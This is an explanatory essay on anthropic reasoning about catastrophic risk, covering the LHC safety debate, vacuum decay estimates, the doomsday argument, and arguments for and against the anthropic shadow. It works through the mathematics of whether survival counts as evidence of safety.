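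Sandberg then asked how large a benefit would justify a small risk of extinction. If the experiment destroys humanity with probability *P* and otherwise makes every life *X* times as good, its expected value is (1 − *P*)*X* times the value of not running it, so it is worth running if *X* is greater than 1/(1 − *P*). For a risk of one in a billion, *X* need only be about 1.000000001. Sandberg suggested that physics had probably done that much good already, most obviously through the World Wide Web, which began at CERN.

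Sandberg's figure of one in a billion matches the paper's yearly limit for natural catastrophes. The paper's limit for colliders is a thousand times lower, at 10⁻¹², and with that limit the necessary improvement falls to one part in a trillion. By using the higher figure, Sandberg made the case for the LHC look weaker than the paper implied.

The calculation is less reassuring if it includes future people. If Kent's 10¹⁷ future lives are at stake, a billionth of their total value equals 100 million lives, and a trillionth equals 100,000. In reply to a similar point, Sandberg said that the number of people cancels out if future generations also benefit. That is correct, but it requires the benefits of one collider to last as long as humanity does. Sandberg conceded that if only the present generation benefited, concern for later ones might outweigh the gain.

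*Three arguments against turning the Large Hadron Collider on*, by the philosopher Nicholas Shackel, used the same formula to reach the opposite conclusion. Shackel denied that running the LHC for a week could improve the sum of all present and future good by a billionth. He added that the rule was wrong anyway, because it would also permit a 50% risk of destroying everything in return for slightly more than doubling its value. Sandberg objected that a ban on all avoidable risks of this kind would forbid trying anything new.

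Ord, who had supplied the original version of Sandberg's calculation, responded with *These are not the probabilities you are looking for*, which gave an early form of the argument about flawed reasoning. By 15 April, in *More LHC Philosophy, This Time with Demons* (2008), Sandberg described the Earth's late formation as calming but far from conclusive.

### The calculated lifetime of the vacuum

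Since then, physicists have measured the masses of the Higgs boson and the top quark well enough to calculate how stable the vacuum should be. The Higgs field fills all of space, and the strength of its interaction with itself helps determine whether a much larger field would have more energy or less. This strength changes with energy, and the top quark, the heaviest known particle, lowers it. In the Standard Model it becomes negative near 10¹⁰ GeV, nearly a million times the LHC's collision energy. If so, the present vacuum does not have the lowest possible energy, and a bubble of the lower-energy state could appear spontaneously through quantum tunnelling.

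*Top-Quark Physics after Evidence for Toponium* (2026) describes the vacuum as metastable, with a lifetime much longer than the age of the Universe. The vacuum could be completely stable if the top quark's mass is below about 171.5 GeV. Some measurements of the mass are close enough to this threshold to allow stability, while another is about 2.6 standard deviations above it.

*Sensitivity of Standard Model Vacuum Stability to Enhanced Scalar Couplings* (2025) quotes a vacuum decay rate of about 10⁻⁶⁰⁰ a year from earlier work. The figure should be a rate per unit of volume, but the paper gives no volume. This hardly affects the conclusion, because the visible Universe has room for only about 10¹²⁵ proton-sized volumes, and even that rate in each of them would give a negligible total.

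The calculated chance that the vacuum would already have decayed is very sensitive to the method used. *On the renormalization-group analysis of the SM* (2025) uses a formula in which this chance contains the factor e^(−1/(6|*a*|)), where *a* measures how negative the self-interaction becomes. If this factor is 10⁻⁸⁰⁰, doubling *a* changes it to 10⁻⁴⁰⁰. The crudest version of the calculation even implies that the vacuum should have decayed long ago.

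All these results assume that the Standard Model holds up to the Planck scale, about 10¹⁵ times the LHC's energy, where physicists expect quantum gravity to matter. New particles that interact with the Higgs field could make the vacuum more or less stable. *A new connection between WIMP dark matter and the hierarchy problem* (2025) considers particles that might cut the vacuum's lifetime below the present age of the Universe unless some other effect stabilizes it. The calculated rate also covers only spontaneous decay, so it does not by itself rule out decay triggered by a collision. Tegmark and Bostrom's limit is hundreds of orders of magnitude weaker, but it covers both kinds of decay and does not depend on the Standard Model being right at untested energies.

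## Later disputes over what survival proves

On 7 December 2005, the day before the communication appeared, *Nature*'s news service published a column about it, *Are you confident about that?* (Ball, 2005). The column reported the result as "one habitable planet is sterilized every 1.1 billion years, with 99.9% probability". This wording presents an upper limit on the rate as the rate itself, when the true average wait could be far longer.

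Ball also likened the paper to the doomsday argument of Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie. The blog post *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* gives a simple version of that argument. Suppose that either a billion or a trillion humans will ever live, that both totals are equally likely beforehand, and that you are about the 45-millionth. If you count as a random draw from all humans, your position is 1,000 times more probable if the total is a billion, so you should expect the human race to end early.

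The doomsday argument and Tegmark and Bostrom's argument both treat us as a random sample of observers, but they rely on different facts. The doomsday argument uses a person's place in the order of human births and needs no data about any danger. It predicts how many people will ever live, whatever causes their extinction, including their own weapons. Tegmark and Bostrom compared the time of Earth's formation with a measured history of planet formation, and their bound covers only natural catastrophes. In the doomsday argument, an early birth is a reason to expect a short future, but Tegmark and Bostrom treated a late-forming planet as a reason to think sterilization is rare.

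Ball complained that the analysis relied on "the mere fact of our existence", but Tegmark and Bostrom had declined to use that fact as evidence. Ball's stronger objection drew on the biostatistician Steven Goodman, who had criticized an argument related to the doomsday argument for assigning equal probabilities to things about which we know nothing. The 2005 paper takes most of its probabilities from planet counts, but it still assumes that we were equally likely to be any observer.

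### The anthropic shadow

In 2010, Bostrom and Sandberg joined the Belgrade astronomer Milan Ćirković to extend the objection to disasters that humanity might survive. They argued in *Anthropic Shadow* that the Earth's record makes such disasters look rarer than they are. The shadow consists of past catastrophes that we could not find in our own history because they would have prevented us from existing.

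Their simplest model has one possible catastrophe, such as an eruption on the scale of Toba in Sumatra, 74,000 years ago. It happens with probability *P*, and if it happens, humans survive with probability *Q*. Observers exist today if there was no eruption, which has probability 1 − *P*, or if there was one and they survived it, which has probability *PQ*. The share of observers with an eruption in their past is therefore *PQ*/(1 − *P* + *PQ*). Dividing the true probability *P* by this share gives what Ćirković and colleagues call the overconfidence parameter:

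(1 − *P* + *PQ*)/*Q*.

Suppose the probability of an eruption is *P* = 0.5 and the probability that humans survive one is *Q* = 0.1. Out of 1,000 histories, 500 include an eruption, and humans survive in 50 of those. That leaves 550 histories with observers, of which 50, or one in 11, have an eruption in the past. The true probability, one in two, is 5.5 times as high. As *Q* approaches zero, this factor grows without limit, so Ćirković and colleagues concluded that history gives no basis for estimating the chance of events that would certainly kill everyone.

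Ćirković and colleagues expected this bias, which they called the anthropic shadow, to matter only where estimates depend mainly on the Earth's own record. Supervolcanoes are the clearest case. Estimates for asteroids and supernovae are less affected because astronomers can also observe these directly. They plotted the ages and sizes of known craters and suggested that the lack of large, young ones might be a sign of the bias. But large impacts are rare, so a short recent period would probably lack them anyway.

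Vacuum decay is the extreme case, with *Q* = 0. Ćirković and colleagues criticized CERN's 2008 safety review for citing the long survival of the solar system, which they considered the same error Hut and Rees had made. They presented the 2005 paper as a way to avoid the bias, but misdescribed its result as a limit of 10⁻⁹ a year on vacuum decay anywhere in the Milky Way. The limit actually applies to how often a bubble reaches a given place, wherever it began. This includes bubbles from the Milky Way, which would cross the galaxy in about 100,000 years. But the galaxy is a tiny part of the region from which bubbles could have reached us, so the corresponding limit for bubbles that start inside it would be far lower.

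### Humanity's 200,000 years

How much the anthropic shadow distorts an estimate of risk depends on how observers come about. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) estimates the natural extinction risk for our own species, which has existed for at least 200,000 years. If natural causes had a one in 14,000 chance of ending it each year, its chance of lasting that long would be about one in a million. The paper concludes that the annual risk is almost certainly below one in 14,000, and probably below one in 87,000. This limit covers only dangers that have stayed constant or declined, so it does not apply to nuclear war or engineered diseases.

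Snyder-Beattie and colleagues then asked whether selection could have produced such a long record. They supposed that early humans had to reach a further stage, such as language or science, before they could study their own past. In their four models, humans reach this stage through a single chance step, a step that becomes more likely with time, several steps in sequence, or after a fixed period.

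With a single chance step, the bias is small however slow the step usually is, and the limit weakens only from one in 14,000 to about one in 12,000. If extinction typically came after 1,000 years, the few lineages that developed science would have done so unusually fast. Their histories would be about 1,000 years long, so a record of 200,000 years would still be surprising.

If science always takes exactly 195,000 years to develop, every species that studies its past will find a record at least that long, and only the last 5,000 years provide evidence about the risk. Models in which science requires many steps, or in which its chance of developing rises very steeply, come close to this. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues thought them implausible. If the period is fixed and the extinction rate is high, the odds against our survival are hundreds of millions to one, and they saw no reason to think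 the early development of science was even less likely than that. They also cited evidence of art and advanced tools in Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

The extreme example in *Nature* assumed a fixed minimum of 4.6 billion years for observers to arise. Suppose instead that evolution has to pass through *k* very improbable steps, any of which could happen early. If sterilization happens every τ years on average, the observers who do appear will typically have taken about *k*τ years. A history as long as the Earth's would then require about 4.6 million such steps if τ is 1,000 years, and about five if τ is 1 billion years. So without a nearly fixed minimum, the Earth's long history is evidence against very frequent sterilization, even allowing for selection. It is much weaker evidence about values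 of τ near 1 billion years, where the 2005 limit lies.

As a check, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues compared their limit with the frequency of known dangers. Their table lists vacuum collapse as rarer than once per billion years, a figure they took from Tegmark and Bostrom's 2005 paper.

### Thomas's Martian

Thomas rejects the idea that the anthropic shadow biases our estimates. In the main example, each generation of Earthlings consists of one person. Before each generation there is an unknown chance *P* of a supervolcanic eruption, and life survives each eruption with a known chance *Q*. Jack, who lives after a great many generations, finds that eruptions preceded a fraction *f* of them and that none ended life. The reasoning of Ćirković and colleagues implies that Jack should suspect *P* is well above *f*. Thomas argues that Jack should expect *P* to be close to *f*, just as someone who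 tosses a coin many times should expect the chance of heads to be close to the share of heads so far.

Thomas supports this with the example of an observer who was never in danger. Jill lives on Mars, where nothing threatens life, and studies the Earth's history. She could have found a dead planet, so she has no selection effect to correct for and can treat the Earth's survival as ordinary evidence. She and Jack then share all their information, including the record of eruptions and the fact that they both exist. The only remaining difference is that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill. Given the shared information, the probability of being Jack, or of being Jill, does not depend on *P*, so learning which one you are cannot favour one value of *P* over another. Jack can therefore treat the Earth's survival as evidence in the same way Jill does.

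Thomas acknowledges that the argument makes a disputable assumption, that Jill should match her expectations to the known chances even when those chances affect how many people exist. Some theories of anthropic reasoning deny this. Thomas replies that we should not have to settle how many people's existence depends on a coin toss before we can say that a fair coin has an even chance of landing heads.

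Thomas does not dispute the arithmetic behind the factor of 5.5. If Jack knew that *P* was one in two and *Q* was 0.1, he should expect eruptions before only about one in 11 past generations. But it does not follow that if he finds eruptions before one in 11, he should conclude that *P* is one in two.

Suppose Jack finds one eruption in a record of 11 generations and compares two values of *P*, one in two and one in 11. The probability that life survives that long is 0.14% at the higher value and 39% at the lower, so survival favours the lower value by about 280 to 1. Among histories in which life survives, finding just one eruption favours the higher value by about 4 to 1. Together, the two facts favour the lower value by about 72 to 1, the same ratio as for a coin that lands heads once in 11 tosses. The 2010 paper used the number of eruptions among surviving histories but left out the probability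 of survival.

Thomas makes the same charge against Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, whose correction for selection was therefore unnecessary, and against the 2005 paper. Tegmark and Bostrom took it as given that observers had evolved and asked what the Earth's late formation added. But we also know that no vacuum decay has reached this place in the 13.7 Gyr since the Big Bang, which has probability

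e^(−13.7/τ).

The probabilities that the Earth would form when it did, and that evolution would take as long as it did, do not depend on τ. They multiply this expression by a constant, which does not affect comparisons between values of τ, so on this view the model of planet formation was unnecessary.

The expression falls to 5% when τ is about 4.5 Gyr, to 1% at about 3 Gyr, and to 0.1% at about 2 Gyr. The corresponding values in the paper are 2.5, 1.6 and 1.1 Gyr. Thomas's objection therefore strengthens the bound, though by less than a factor of two.

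Whether survival counts as evidence matters more for the dangers that Kent had removed from the original argument, those that threaten a planet only once it exists. If it does count, the probability of lasting 4.6 Gyr is e^(−4.6/τ), where τ is the mean time to catastrophe. This would give a lower limit on τ of about 1.5 Gyr at the 5% level and 0.7 Gyr at 0.1%, usable limits that require no evidence from other planets. The hypothesis that the Earth's surroundings are sterilized every 1,000 years, which Tegmark and Bostrom said survival could not exclude, would become absurd.

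### This planet, or some planet somewhere

Another of Thomas's examples clarifies the disagreement. David wants to know whether a Mediterranean diet is good for the heart, so he seeks out ten centenarians who follow it. None of them has had a fatal heart attack, but this is almost no evidence for the diet, because he would have found centenarians even if it were unhealthy. If he had picked ten young people on the diet at random and all had lived to 100, that would have been strong evidence.

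If our evidence is that this planet survived, we are like David with the young people. The Earth might have been destroyed, and Thomas's formula measures how much we learn from the fact that it wasn't. We are like David with the centenarians if our evidence is only that some observers exist somewhere. In that case the 2005 method is sound, because a large enough universe will have survivors whether τ is long or short, and we can learn about τ only from something that varies among them, such as formation time.

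The choice greatly affects the strength of the evidence. In the earlier toy case, with planets forming at 5 and 9.1 Gyr, the Earth's late formation favours a τ of 10 Gyr over 1 Gyr by about 24 to 1. Survival for 13.7 Gyr favours 10 Gyr by more than 200,000 to 1.

In a small universe, survival is evidence of a lower risk, whether survivors treat themselves as a random sample of the observers who exist or also give extra weight to hypotheses with more observers. *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* considers a single inhabited world with either a 99% or a 10% chance of destroying itself in a cold war. If the two risks are equally likely beforehand, survivors should favour the lower one by 90 to 1 under either approach. The planets we can see hardly make the universe large in this sense when the risk is vacuum decay, because one bubble destroys every planet in its path.

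Even in a large universe, whether survival is evidence of safety depends on who else exists. Suppose that every planet at risk has a safe neighbour with the same population, as the Earth has Mars in Thomas's story. If half the planets at risk survive, a third of all observers live on them. If one in 100 survives, only 1% do. Anyone who turns out to live on a planet that was at risk therefore has evidence that such planets usually survive. Without the safe neighbours, every observer lives on a planet that was at risk and survived, however few there are, so a random observer learns nothing about the survival rate from living on one. Vacuum decay is like the second case, since a bubble that destroyed the Earth would soon destroy Mars. Thomas would answer that Jack's evidence about the Earth is the same whether or not Jill exists, but someone who reasons by random sampling cannot accept that.

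Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, distinguish two ways of stating such evidence. A person can say "someone with exactly my memories exists", or "someone with exactly my memories exists and, of all observers, I am that one". The first statement becomes more probable as the number of observers grows, because each observer is another chance for those memories to arise. Brewer and colleagues object that this favours heavily populated universes before anyone has made an astronomical observation. They prefer the second, whose probability is divided by the total number of observers and so depends on the share of observers in a given situation.

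The first statement, applied to vacuum decay, ranks values of τ exactly as Thomas's formula does, unless the universe is so large that somebody would have those memories anyway. The second makes the kind of comparison Tegmark and Bostrom made, but also counts the 4.6 Gyr that evolution took here. Counting that time adds no evidence if evolution always takes that long, but if evolution can go much faster, the Earth's slow history is further evidence against a short τ, so the 2005 limit is cautious.

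### The case for the shadow

The essay *Against Anthropic Shadow* uses a gamble to argue that survival is evidence about risk. You pick one of two guns at random. One fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. You pull the trigger, survive, and have to play again. If survival told you nothing, you would have no reason to keep the same gun. But people who keep it survive both rounds about half the time, while those who switch survive both about once in 1,000. In the comments, Jonas Moss first argued that survivors learn nothing because they can never observe the other outcome, but he later withdrew the argument.

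The example is less decisive for planets, because the player was alive before the shot and could have expected to die, while nobody was around 4.6 billion years ago to wonder whether the Earth would last. Defenders of the shadow can therefore accept the argument about the guns and still say that we resemble the centenarians, whom David would never have met had they died young.

According to *Against Anthropic Shadow*, defenders of the anthropic shadow must assume that there are many inhabited planets and that we should compare ourselves only with observers at the same point in their planet's history. The first assumption is easy to grant. In support of something like the second, defenders say that the relevant observers are those able to think about selection effects, who have existed on Earth for only a few decades. But it is hard to say what "the same point" would mean for alien life. Bostrom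 had rejected the doomsday argument in *Anthropic Bias* because its conclusion depends on which observers one chooses to count, and the shadow has the same weakness. A narrower definition of observers also does little to answer Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, because it makes the last step to becoming an observer slower, and in their single-step model even an extremely slow step hardly changes the limit.

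A better argument is that dangerous planets may greatly outnumber safe ones. Suppose that for every perfectly safe planet there are 1,000 on which life has a 1% chance of lasting as long as ours. Ten of those will have observers for each safe one that does, so most observers will owe their existence to luck and should expect danger ahead. Thomas's reasoning allows for this. Survival is strong evidence of safety, since it cuts the odds of being on a dangerous planet from 1,000:1 to 10:1, but the starting odds still outweigh it. Some dangers might also be necessary for life. Comets may have brought the Earth its water, and an impact cleared the way for mammals, so there may be no habitable planets free of impacts. Vacuum decay is different, because if the laws of physics are the same everywhere, every planet faces the same risk.

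Defenders of the anthropic shadow also appeal to consistency. If life's origin on Earth cannot show that life is common, as Bostrom had argued, it seems arbitrary to count life's survival as evidence of safety. One answer is to count both as evidence, since a Martian who discovered life on Earth would think it more likely that life is common. *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026) makes a related argument that selection explains why nobody observes a lifeless world but does not by itself explain why there is any life. Burock's *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning* (2025) contends that observers raise no special problem, since the same reasoning applies to anything drawn by an uncertain selection process.

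A last reason for caution applies whoever is right about survival. If a natural system is close to a threshold that only a new kind of human activity would cross, its long stability is poor evidence about what that activity will do. A snow slope, for example, can hold all winter and give way under the first skier. Thomas and the 2005 paper both model disasters that occur at a constant rate, without human involvement.
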